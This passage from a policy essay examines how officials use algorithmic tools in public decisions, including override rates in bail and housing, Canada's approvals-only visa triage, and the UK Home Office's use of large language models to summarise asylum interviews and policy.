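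Override rates can also mislead because disagreeing often uses up something scarce. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) consider caseworkers who place homeless households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is more stable and in short supply. A standing rule favours the most vulnerable household. A caseworker may see that another household would benefit more, but she can depart from the rule only so many times before the places run out or her manager loses patience.

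Their model shows when she should save an override for later. Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. At each decision there is an even chance that departing from the rule would help at all, and if it would, the average gain is 10 points on some scale of welfare. If she waits, her expected gain is half of 10, or 5, so she should override now only if the gain is at least 5. If it is 4, she should follow a recommendation she knows is worse, and an auditor who looked at her record would see agreement.

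Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their overall size. If every possible gain in the example were ten times as large, the value of waiting would grow by the same factor, and the caseworker would override exactly as often. A sensible caseworker waits if a few cases offer enormous gains, but uses her overrides early if most gains are similar. So two offices could have identical override rates even if one office's overrides did ten times as much good.

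The model assumes that the caseworker knows how much each household would gain, which real caseworkers often do not. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also looked at records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently left it and freed up places. Overrides were also most frequent on Mondays and early in the financial year, though the researchers warn that staffing and intake schedules could explain this timing. The researchers also inferred the "recommendations" from past placements, rather than taking them from a working tool, and counted departures from the inferred rule as overrides. Still, caseworkers' judgement is unlikely to be better on Mondays, so the records give a reason not to treat an override rate as a measure of judgement.

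### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Researchers can calculate whether overrides improve decisions only if they can tell which recommendations were sound and which were wrong. This is largely possible for bail, because a released defendant either appears in court or does not, but researchers still have to estimate what detained people would have done. In asylum cases, the errors may never come to light, in which case nobody can tell how many of them officials corrected.

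People with different values will judge the same override differently. When Allegheny screeners chose not to investigate a family despite a high score, someone who thinks the state intrudes too readily on poor families may think the screeners corrected the tool, while someone who wants to find every abused child may think they made a mistake.

Green sees a basic flaw in oversight policies. Agencies adopt algorithms for consistency and require human discretion for flexibility, but they seldom specify which should take priority when the two conflict. Every override makes the system less consistent, so whether it looks like a failure or a success depends on which of the two the observer wanted.

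A supervisor can still judge an official's conduct, whether or not the official agrees with the tool, by asking whether she considered the relevant facts, gave reasons she actually relied on, and stayed within the law. These questions are less satisfying than a percentage for accuracy, but the agency could calculate that percentage only by first treating one side of the dispute as correct.

### Why the studies disagree

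The findings differ partly because the tasks do. In the teacher experiments, participants had the conflicting evidence in front of them and nothing else to do. A screener whose office gets 80 calls that day, or a caseworker with a productivity target, may not read far enough to find such evidence. Brief experiments therefore probably understate deference, and they also leave out the effect of using a tool for years. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias has appeared mainly in fields with a long history of reliable automated systems, and that such systems are still fairly new in frontline public work. Officials who have seen a tool be right several hundred times may check it less than volunteers who have just started using it.

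Having information that the tool lacks seems to matter more. The Allegheny screeners heard the caller, and the judges who beat the algorithm appear to have used information it didn't have. The police in London had hardly any knowledge to add. Green, drawing on older research into automation, argues that overseers face an impossible task because agencies adopt a tool that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This argument is persuasive when the staff and the tool have the same information. But an official who has learned one decisive fact about a case can correct the tool on that case without being better at prediction in general.

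However, officials who have information the tool lacks don't always override it well. A judge sees the defendant's face, hears his tone of voice and may remember a terrible case from last month. The risk score includes none of this, and some of it should be left out. In the bail study, the judges who made worse decisions were more likely to overreact to dramatic events, and a judge who overreacts feels just as well informed as one who has learned something relevant.

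Incentives can then push the errors in one direction. Newspapers will print a judge's name if she releases a man who goes on to kill someone, but nobody will know if she detains a man who would have gone home and come to court on time. A judge who overrides recommendations to release far more often than recommendations to detain may be protecting herself, whatever she thinks of the tool. Social workers face similar pressure. Snow describes children's services as notoriously averse to risk, which may be why the one person who deferred to a tool did so when it indicated cause for concern.

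A recommendation can also change these incentives. In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases. She thinks this happened because judges could blame the recommendation if something went wrong. The judges may have already believed that these defendants should be released, and only needed a way to share the blame. To an observer, this looks the same as automation bias, but better training about the tool's error rate would not affect a judge who is mainly worried about criticism in the press.

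These three differences explain much of the conflict between the Allegheny County and Kentucky findings. Screeners had information about each call and could use it to discount a score that made little sense. Kentucky judges had a default that favoured release, but detention was safer for their reputations. This is an interpretation of separate studies, and no experiment has varied the information and the incentives together while holding the office and the tool constant. It suggests that Green's question about whether people can oversee algorithms is too general to have one answer.

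### Evidence older than the tools

Nearly all of this research concerns scores, flags and short recommendations. The Allegheny studies examined a statistical tool from 2016, the Dutch police saw a mock system in 2021, and even the bail papers from 2025 analyse officials' use of older risk assessments. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a large language model, but as a replacement for the judge rather than an adviser. The Home Office has piloted language models with asylum caseworkers, but for summaries and searches, not to recommend outcomes.

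Language models may influence officials more than risk scores do. A risk score is only a number, with no reasons for an official to dispute, whereas a language model can give several paragraphs of reasons that refer to the applicant's own documents. Green cites studies in which people trusted recommendations more when they came with explanations, even when the recommendation was wrong or the explanation had no connection with how the algorithm worked. The explanations that failed to sway the Dutch police officers were only a sentence or two long, so officials may be less resistant to a language model's longer ones.

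Detailed reasons can also make checking easier. If a model's stated reasons include an unexplained bank deposit, an officer can look for an explanation, whereas a score of seven out of ten gives her nothing specific to check. Whether she looks will depend on her workload and on what happens to her if she disagrees with the model. An experiment could settle the matter by giving real caseworkers a mixture of sound and faulty recommendations from a current model, under their normal time limits, and counting both the errors they caught and the sound recommendations they rejected.

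## Does it help to let tools approve but never refuse?

An agency can avoid some of these problems by not letting its tools recommend refusals. Under approvals-only automation, software may approve an application, but a person must make every decision to refuse. An official who trusts such a tool too much may approve someone she should have refused, but that mistake does not harm the applicant. Canada has sorted visitor-visa applications this way since 2018, and it has published enough about the system for outsiders to trace how it handles an application.

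### How a file moves through the Canadian system

Suppose the wedding in the invented visa case is in Toronto, and the dressmaker's aunt has also applied for a visa. The aunt visited Canada four years ago and left on time. The dressmaker has never been there and has an old refusal on her file.

Each woman must be both eligible and admissible. She is eligible if she meets the requirements of the visa, including that she will leave when it expires, and admissible if nothing in her background, such as a criminal record, bars her from Canada. The triage system can approve only eligibility, and only for some applicants.

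The system starts with rules that experienced visa officers wrote. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, explains that these rules pick out files that show signs of ineligibility or inadmissibility, or that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. All these files go straight to an officer.

The rest go through a decision tree, which sorts files through a series of questions. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government records, the immigration department (IRCC) built the tree with software that searched past applications for combinations of facts that reliably led to approval or refusal. IRCC keeps the questions secret, partly to prevent fraud. One question might be whether Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the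 past ten years, since IRCC (2022) gives this as an example of a routine file.

The tree puts each file in one of three tiers. In tier 1, which would probably include the aunt, the software approves eligibility without an officer. An officer would probably decide the dressmaker's eligibility, either because she was placed in a higher tier or because her old refusal sent her file straight to an officer.

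An officer checks both women's admissibility, makes the final decision, and can overturn the software's finding that the aunt is eligible. But Nalbandian reports that officers have instructions not to reconsider eligibility unless new information comes up while they check admissibility or the passport.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's published impact assessment of the system. In the assessment, the department repeats its rule on refusals and adds that officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis of a file.

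### What the published reviews cover

The assessment rated the system level II (moderate effects) under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Directive lets software decide alone at that level, so the department's rule on refusals is stricter than the Directive requires.

The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a long answer. The department answered that the system would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only favourable findings. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) makes the same argument for a similar tool that sorts work-permit applications, concluding that the tool causes no negative impacts itself because it can only approve. The argument is sound for the people the tool approves, but it leaves out how the sorting affects everyone else.

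The National Research Council, a federal research body, also reviewed the visitor-visa system. It called the methodology "excellent", supported retraining the models every three months, and recommended experimenting with more complex models, including random forests and neural networks. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, which often makes its predictions more accurate, but no single path of questions explains the result.

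IRCC kept single decision trees because it could explain them. Someone who had worked on the system told Nalbandian that a more opaque model had not performed much better. Lawyers, policy staff and migration officers review the rules before use and can remove any that rely on something irrelevant or unfair, which would be much harder with a neural network. But neither applicants nor the officers who decide their cases can see the rules.

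The review dates from 2018, before the Directive took effect. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the Directive requires departments to consider. The review also came four years before IRCC added a model for all countries other than China and India. Das and colleagues say the reviewers looked mainly at how the department built its models and much less at how officers made decisions. Nalbandian points out that the Council belongs to the same government as IRCC, and recommends a review by an outside body with no stake in the result.

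### What the design protects

The design prevents a faulty rule from refusing anyone by itself. If the tree wrongly classifies the aunt as a complex case, she waits longer, but an officer considers her eligibility just as before the system existed.

It also means the dressmaker's officer does not see a score or the word "refuse", either of which could sway her judgement. She does not have to justify an override, because the tool has not recommended anything.

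Officers who process work permits do see how the tool has sorted each file. IRCC trains them not to be influenced by the sorting, and their manual states that the groups give no guidance on an applicant's risk. Training has not eliminated automation bias in experiments, so withholding the result is probably safer than warning officers to ignore it. IRCC also has a separate tool that looks for patterns of fraud and helps select files for extra checks. According to the 2026 briefing for the minister, the department does not share this tool's output directly with the officers who decide applications.

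When the tool's analysis is hidden, the officer does not learn why the tool failed to clear a file. This would be a serious defect if she had to check the tool's result, as officials who review airline passenger matches do. But the officer in the dressmaker's case makes a fresh decision, so she needs the evidence in the file more than the tool's analysis of it.

Approvals-only automation does not improve refusals. An officer who refuses twice as many people as a colleague with similar files can continue to do so. The design keeps software from making these decisions worse, but officers also lose any help a good recommendation might have given them.

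### What officers can infer from the queue

The department describes its tiers as levels of complexity, not risk. But its officers' rules partly check for signs of ineligibility, so files that the system labels complex are probably refused more often.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and officers working without the tool would refuse 200 of them, or 20 per cent. The tool clears 500 people, all of whom the officers would have approved. The officers are left with 500 files, including all 200 they would refuse, so their refusal rate rises to 40 per cent, even though the applications are no weaker and the tool has made no mistakes. An officer who knew only that the tool had not cleared a file should think it twice as likely to end in refusal as an average application.

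Keeping the analysis secret does not necessarily hide this fact from officers. They must be able to recognise the cleared files, because they have instructions not to reopen eligibility on them. An officer who has to decide eligibility can therefore usually infer that the tool did not clear the applicant.

One of the department's checks makes this inference a little less reliable. Nalbandian reports that IRCC gave 10 per cent of each day's cleared files to officers for a full decision, without telling them that the model had approved these applicants. In the example, that adds 50 good files to the pile, so officers refuse 200 out of 550, or 36 per cent. If the department mixed in half the cleared files, the rate would fall to 27 per cent, but it would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

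An officer with no other information would be right to take the 40 per cent into account. But she has the whole file, which probably contains whatever stopped the tool from clearing it, such as the dressmaker's old refusal. If she is also suspicious of an applicant for being in the queue, she counts the same fact twice, as she might with a risk score. Suppose this leads officers to refuse one in 20, or 15, of the 300 people in the queue whom they would otherwise have approved. The department could still truthfully say that its tool neither refused anybody nor recommended a refusal.

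The tool could also help the applicants it doesn't clear by giving officers more time for their files. Suppose an office used to spend six minutes on each of 1,000 applications, or 6,000 minutes in total. If the tool clears half of them and each cleared file takes one minute, those take 500 minutes, which leaves 11 minutes for each of the others.

This benefit depends on the department letting officers keep the saved time instead of giving them more files. IRCC reports that the system makes routine files 87 per cent faster to assess, but that does not show how long officers spend on the rest. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* interviews immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend an average of under two minutes reviewing each temporary resident application. If that average includes cleared files,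 the dressmaker might get more than two minutes, but she would get 11 only if the time were split very unevenly.

### Two groups with equally good cases

A tool that never refuses anyone can still put one group at a disadvantage by approving another more often. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom deserve a visa. The tool makes no wrong approvals, but it approves 60 per cent of group A and only 40 per cent of group B. Officers decide the remaining cases and treat both groups alike. They refuse everyone who does not deserve a visa and wrongly refuse one in ten of those who do. As a result, they wrongly refuse 20 people in group A and 40 in group B.

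| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who deserve a visa | 800 | 800 |
| Applicants the tool clears | 600 | 400 |
| Applicants left for officers | 400 | 600 |
| Deserving applicants left for officers | 200 | 400 |
| Wrongful refusals | 20 | 40 |
| All refusals | 220 | 240 |

The officers are not biased against group B, but it has twice as many wrongful refusals because more of its deserving members go through a full review, where officers sometimes make mistakes. Without those mistakes, each group would have 200 refusals, but twice as many deserving people in group B would still have to wait for a full review.

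An auditor who looked only at the officers' decisions could wrongly conclude that group A is at a disadvantage, because officers refuse 55 per cent of the group A files they receive (220 out of 400) and only 40 per cent of the group B files (240 out of 600). Group A's members actually do better overall, but to see this the auditor would have to count everyone who applied, including the people the tool cleared.

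Canada's system could plausibly produce such a gap. If an earlier approval makes a file routine, people from countries whose citizens Canada often refused will qualify for routine treatment less often. The model may also have learned prejudice from past decisions. New Canadian Media reports that a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias was a factor in low study-permit approval rates for French-speaking Africans. That finding was about study permits, so it does not show that the visitor-visa tool is biased.

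IRCC reviews its rules for discriminatory effects before using them. But Das and colleagues found that the impact assessment mentions testing for gender bias and contains little about nationality or wealth. A rule can also pass review because it looks reasonable, yet still clear one group more often than another.

### What applicants understand about the process

Das and colleagues compared the official documents with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by subject, then closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas. They describe three "asymmetries" between the department's account of the system and applicants' experience.

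The epistemic asymmetry is that government reviewers can inspect the rules and records, while applicants have to guess how much money or property is enough. One post concerned a man who needed a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours. An officer refused him because of his finances, although he had reported having C$1,500 for the stay. His friend asked other users, "Is this not enough?"

The jurisdictional asymmetry arises because the official documents describe one procedure for everybody, but the people applying come from countries with very different access to visas. Applicants asked each other whether their nationality mattered and whether having an American visa would speed things up.

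The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns how delays affect people's lives and families. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, but officers had refused her parents visas once before. A visa that arrived in January would not have helped her, though the department's assessment treats the effects of a refusal as reversible.

The three groups made up only about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160. Reddit users are not typical of all applicants, and people with problems have more reason to post. The researchers could not recover deleted posts, and they do not claim that the sample represents public opinion. The posts don't show how the tool sorted anyone's file, and a delay could reflect the number of applications. The study is therefore good evidence that some applicants cannot make sense of their results, but it does not show that triage caused their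 refusals or delays. The criticism about timing needs less evidence, because a single missed birth or wedding shows that some effects are irreversible.

According to New Canadian Media, IRCC replies that officers assess every application "fairly and consistently", whatever the applicant's country of origin. The department adds that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. On its account, the dressmaker gets a full decision on the merits, and missing the fast queue does not count against her. This may be how officers are supposed to work, but the queue could still influence them without their noticing.

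The department also said that its tools do not make decisions. But IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the visitor-visa tool under "Automated decision making", because it approves eligibility automatically. The department could more easily defend the narrower claim that its tools do not refuse applications.

### What the department has measured

IRCC's best published evidence comes from its daily test of files the model had cleared. From the launch until February 2020, officers agreed with the model 99 per cent of the time. The test was well designed because the officers did not know which applications the model had approved. But the figure comes from the department itself, predates the worldwide model, and covers only favourable findings, so it does not show whether officers wrongly refuse people whom the model did not clear.

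The department could test those refusals in a similar way, by giving some of the files to a second officer who does not know the first result and measuring how often officers disagree. To find out whether the queue itself causes refusals, it could randomly exempt some new applications from triage and send them to officers in an ordinary mixed pile. If the exempt applicants were refused less often overall, the sorting would be the likely cause.

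According to Nalbandian, IRCC also tracks people who misbehave after arriving in Canada and reconsiders how it uses the model based on what it finds. This can reveal mistaken approvals, but the department has no equivalent way to discover that someone it refused would have gone home on time. Its monitoring therefore gives it more reasons to tighten the rules than to loosen them.

There appears to be little outside scrutiny. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven results. *Drawing the Line*, by the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026), describes independent audits of the department's automation as limited and not consistently public. In IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), the department told parliament that nobody had found it in breach of the Directive. But a department can comply fully with the Directive without knowing whether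 its triage leads to more refusals.

### Whether other agencies could copy the design

IRCC has used this design in several other programmes, with different limits on what the software can approve. When private groups sponsor a refugee, a tool can approve the sponsors' part of a routine application, but officers assess the refugee. For travellers who do not need a visa, software can approve both eligibility and admissibility and issue an electronic travel authorisation.

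Evidence from other countries is much weaker. Australia explored a similar idea, but that does not show it adopted Canada's design. New Zealand used a different form of triage that placed visa applicants in high, medium or low risk categories, according to RNZ's *'Like swimming in crocodile waters'* (2020). A "high risk" label gives an officer the kind of anchor that Canada tries to keep from its visitor-visa officers.

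Letting tools approve but never refuse works best when approving one person takes nothing away from another. Where the number of visas is not capped, for example, granting one does not use up a visa that someone else could have had. An agency with 50 homes and 200 homeless families cannot separate approvals from refusals, because each family it approves leaves one home fewer for the rest. If software filled all 50 homes, it would in effect have refused the other 150 families.

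This approach also works only when one answer clearly favours the person most affected. A visitor wants a visa, and a defendant wants to go home before trial, so an agency can identify the decisions that would hurt them and reserve those for officials. In child protection, no answer is clearly favourable. Closing a report of abuse without an investigation may suit the parents but leave the child in danger, while investigating may protect the child or put an innocent family through months of distress.

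## What happens to judgement when a tool summarises the case?

The British Home Office has given its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. One summarises the applicant's interview, and the other searches and summarises policy on the applicant's country. Neither can refuse a claim or recommend a refusal, so both would satisfy Canada's rule. But a caseworker can weigh only the facts she knows about, and a summary affects which facts she sees first and, if she reads nothing else, determines which she sees at all.

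### A detail on page 31

Suppose a bus driver who took protesters to a demonstration has claimed asylum in Britain. On page 31 of his 50-page interview transcript, he mentions that the police who beat him demanded the names of "the other organisers". The tool's summary states that he drove protesters for money, that police later beat him, and that he has no interest in politics. The summary is accurate but omits the demand for names, which is his best evidence that the police took him for an opponent.

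That omission could decide the claim. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which three barristers wrote for the digital-rights campaign group Open Rights Group, explains the legal test. A caseworker must first decide whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that would make him fear persecution. She then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that he would be persecuted for it if he returned. An opinion that the police wrongly attribute to him can count, but a caseworker who read only the summary might not consider it.

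An official can override a recommendation she disagrees with, but the summary of the driver's case contains no recommendation to override. If the summary influenced her, an auditor who counted overrides would not detect it.

A tired caseworker could also miss the detail on page 31 without any software, and a good summary might put it in the first line. The barristers accept that making long transcripts easier to digest would probably improve decisions. The useful comparison is therefore between what summaries leave out and what hurried readers miss, and the Home Office has not published one.

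### What the two tools do

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools, Asylum Case Summarisation and Asylum Policy Search. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to turn an interview transcript into a short document. Its designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source.

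The policy-search tool works like a chatbot. A caseworker types a question, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant country policy notes and past responses to requests for country information. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the tool produces "summaries of summaries", because the country notes are themselves summaries. The group also objects that the tool relies almost entirely on Home Office documents. A caseworker who read the notes directly would have equally narrow sources, but would avoid a second round of selection.

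The Home Office did try to protect caseworkers' autonomy. It says they cannot decide a claim using either tool alone, and need to open the full policy note as well as the search tool's answer. It also limited what the search tool can do, to discourage over-reliance. The department logs every question caseworkers ask the search tool, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

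These measures keep the software from proposing an outcome, but they do less to make anyone read the evidence. A caseworker can open a policy note with a click and look only at the paragraph the tool already summarised.

The search tool is easier to check than the summary tool. Users in the pilot reported that 82 per cent of their queries returned enough information and references, although the barristers assumed that its answers had no references either.

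### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office tested each tool in two asylum offices, comparing caseworkers who had it with colleagues who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
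| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

The summary saved 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. The policy-search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision.

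Specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9 per cent because these were inaccurate or had missing information. In the survey, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. The Home Office excluded the six responses from the second phase, so this percentage appears to represent six people out of 26. Only 42 per cent thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. (Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* turned this into the share who got the "correct information", which is a different complaint.)

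The department found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers examined a sample from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's system for grading casework, and similar proportions passed. But the department did not report the sample sizes. Even if reviewers had examined all 334 cases with summaries and all 95 without, and about half had passed, a difference of up to 11 percentage points could have been due to chance.

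The grading itself may also be unreliable. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that only 28 per cent of checks on how specialists graded decisions produced a satisfactory score in the year to March 2025, which included the pilots. As the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, Tuckett could demand internal records that campaigners cannot get.

The barristers' more basic objection is that the Home Office should have measured whether the summaries identified the relevant facts. A decision can look well reasoned to a reviewer who does not know which material the decision-maker did not read.

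Checking every summary in advance was the right way to protect applicants during a trial, but it kept the worst summaries away from caseworkers, so the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would notice a bad one. To find out, the department could give them practice files in which the summary omits a decisive fact, then count how many mention that fact in their decisions.

The time savings are uncertain too, because caseworkers logged their own cases, the department chose offices that were available, and it does not report randomly assigning people to the groups. No interviewee thought that a summary had influenced a decision, but the practitioner in Snow's interviews who deferred to warning flags had also said that she would not.

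### From the pilots to every caseworker

The Home Office gave the policy-search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. By then it had little new evidence about the summaries. On 20 April the minister for border security and asylum, Alex Norris (2026), told parliament in *Asylum* that the summary tool was not yet in operational use, and gave the pilot's 9 per cent as its error rate. On the same day a second minister, Tapp (2026), wrote in *Asylum* that the full roll-out was due that month.

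The department's own researchers had recommended fixing any limitations before a full roll-out, monitoring accuracy in the early stages, and doing a full evaluation afterwards. In October, after a six-month investigation, Open Rights Group reported that specialists had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. It found that errors were more common in these samples than in the pilot, that nobody checked the quality of the search tool's answers, and that the Home Office had no plans for an independent audit. Two members of parliament had helped the investigation by asking ministers written questions.

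The group also claims that the summaries have no quality assurance, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure for how many specialists checked. It presumably means that nobody routinely checks a summary before a caseworker uses it.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports figures from a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed. The figures do not account for the other 19. Open Rights Group's executive summary supports the general finding but does not include the 45 failures, so that number rests on Illingworth's account of the reply.

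The true failure rate could be lower than 22 per cent. Any summary that failed or that a specialist flagged went to a second review, and 30 of those 56 summaries failed it. If the second reviewers were right and had seen every doubtful summary, about 15 per cent of the 203 were bad.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the pilot's 9 per cent, because the test has changed. A summary now fails if a specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a low score for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. The bus driver's summary might therefore pass, because everything in it is true.

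The 0.3 per cent also appears to be an estimate, because Illingworth writes that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. He assumes one for each of the 17,515 cases the department handles in an average month, or about 70,000 over four months. If many of those cases had no summary, specialists checked more than 0.3 per cent of the summaries.

A random sample of 203 would be large enough to give a rough error rate, even if it is a small percentage of the total. The main problem is that most applicants now depend on the caseworker to notice when a summary is wrong. In the pilot, a specialist withdrew a bad summary before it reached a caseworker. Caseworkers can report faults to an inbox, but according to Illingworth it received only seven reports in four months.

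### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

Ministers reply that a faulty summary should not matter, because caseworkers have to read everything anyway. Norris said in an answer on 28 April that they must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted in support of it. But *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by an Open Rights Group campaigner and a university colleague, says that caseworkers have no duty to check the tools' outputs against the sources. A caseworker could read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary.

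Illingworth and the barristers both think the duty to read everything contradicts the promised time saving. The 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

A more innocent explanation is that a caseworker may read a transcript carefully, work on other claims, and need a reminder weeks later. Users in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. If the tool saved a second full reading, the caseworker would still have read the evidence properly once. The Home Office's published times do not separate first readings from later ones, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

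The inspectorate's findings suggest why caseworkers might take shortcuts. In its survey of caseworkers in July 2025, 84 per cent of the 252 who answered said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2 per cent said quality. Over the following months, no core asylum office was meeting its quality target. Inspectors also found that some interviewers had asked applicants to keep their answers short, and a summary of an interview cannot include details the applicant had no chance to give.

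Tuckett found that the policy-search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability. Tuckett also found evidence that staff had improperly used general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with it. In the survey, 38 per cent of caseworkers had used the policy-search tool, 2 per cent the summary tool and 15 per cent some other AI tool. Among those who gave a view, 40 per cent agreed that AI tools had made them more productive and 28 per cent disagreed.

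These answers covered all the AI tools that people had used, and most came within weeks of the search tool's roll-out. The inspection ended before the summary tool was generally released, so it provides good evidence about pressure on caseworkers but none about how they now treat the summaries.

### The legal challenge and the call for suspension

Much of the March 2026 legal opinion depends on whether caseworkers read the source material themselves. A caseworker has a duty to take all relevant material into account, and the barristers argue that it's not enough for a tool to have done so. They see no problem under this duty if she considers all of the source material herself, but a court could find the decision unlawful if she relies on a summary that omits something important. From what they know of current practice, the barristers do not think caseworkers are fettering their discretion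 or handing the decision to a machine.

Some of their other arguments concern the Home Office more than the individual caseworker. They believe that before adopting the tools, it had a duty to investigate their accuracy, their effect on decisions and the risk of discrimination. They also argue that inaccurate summaries would breach data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and lets people correct it.

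They are firmer about secrecy. They think that, in fairness, the Home Office should tell applicants when it uses AI on their claims and show them the summaries, and that not telling them is likely to be unlawful. The Home Office has refused to tell applicants, saying that the summary is only an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. That is a reasonable answer if the summary never affects a decision, but nobody has shown this. Applicants who do not know about a summary cannot challenge errors in it.

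The opinion is careful, but a campaign group paid for it and it does not bind any court. Open Rights Group hopes the opinion will help applicants bring challenges, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, help the applicants affected, and commission an independent audit. On 27 October, the group announced a broader study of AI in the immigration system in *New report*, accusing the government of introducing the technology in "near total secrecy".

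The Home Office responded that trained specialists make asylum decisions and that AI helps them process interview records and country information. It also said that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian article.

This reply does not address the critics' main worry about these two tools, though it would be a good answer to a claim that software decides who gets asylum. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove told Context that a human may decide based on inaccurate information in a summary, and training does not supply a fact that the caseworker hasn't seen.

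Suspending the tools would also harm applicants, by making them wait longer. In September 2025, 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision. If the pilots' figures hold, the two tools together would save an hour a case, or about 62,000 hours across that backlog. At roughly 1,600 working hours a year, this equals a year's work by 39 people. That saving is worthwhile, but small compared with the loss of the 882 caseworkers who left between April 2024 and May 2025.

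The case for suspending the summary tool is stronger than the case for suspending the search tool, because the summary tool has a high reported failure rate and gives no references. The search tool's error rate is unknown, since the pilot measured only users' confidence in it. The Home Office could estimate this rate by checking a sample of the questions and answers against the policy notes.

### Summaries in the appeal tribunals

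If the Home Office refuses an applicant, AI may summarise the case again on appeal. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Copilot, while 104,400 asylum appeals are waiting. Home Office caseworkers are not allowed to use Copilot for interviews or decisions.

Judges can use the tool to outline a case, index and summarise the evidence, build a timeline, and list the issues in dispute. They must not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments. The courts service says the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not weigh evidence.

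Summary is hard to separate from analysis here, because a list of disputed issues reflects somebody's view of what the case is about. If the list included whether the bus driver was honest but left out what the police believed about him, the judge would prepare for the wrong argument.

An appeal hearing offers better protection than a caseworker's office, because the driver or his lawyer can point the judge to page 31. That protection is much less useful to someone without a lawyer. Judges can also ask the tool whether a draft decision has dealt with the evidence and the parties' arguments, which could catch something the judge missed. But if the tool compares the draft with a summary, it will miss whatever the summary left out.

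### Safeguards that suit a summary

Linking every sentence of a summary to the passage that supports it makes invented or distorted statements much easier to spot. A caseworker who read that the driver had no interest in politics could click through to his answer and see what he said next. But links don't reveal omissions, because a fact left out of the summary has no sentence to link from.

The barristers suggest that a tool could index the transcript instead, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index can also miss a passage, but it directs the caseworker to the applicant's own words rather than a paraphrase. The Home Office should also treat a low relevance score as grounds for failing a summary, because omissions are the errors caseworkers are least able to see.

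Applicants who saw the summary before the decision could point out what it omits. The driver would know at once that the police's demand for names was missing. He would need the summary in a language he reads, enough time to respond, and ideally a lawyer, all of which cost money and delay the decision. The department could limit both by sending summaries only to people it is inclined to refuse, but faults that lead it to grant an application wrongly might then go unnoticed.

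The caseworker could also read the transcript before seeing the summary. She would lose the time saving on the first reading but keep it whenever she returned to the file. The software could enforce this order by withholding the summary until she had written a short note of the facts that mattered, then showing her the two side by side. If her note included what was on page 31 but the summary left it out, she could report the fault. If only the summary included it, she would see that she had missed it and could go back to the transcript before deciding.

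## What makes it practicable for an official to reject a recommendation?

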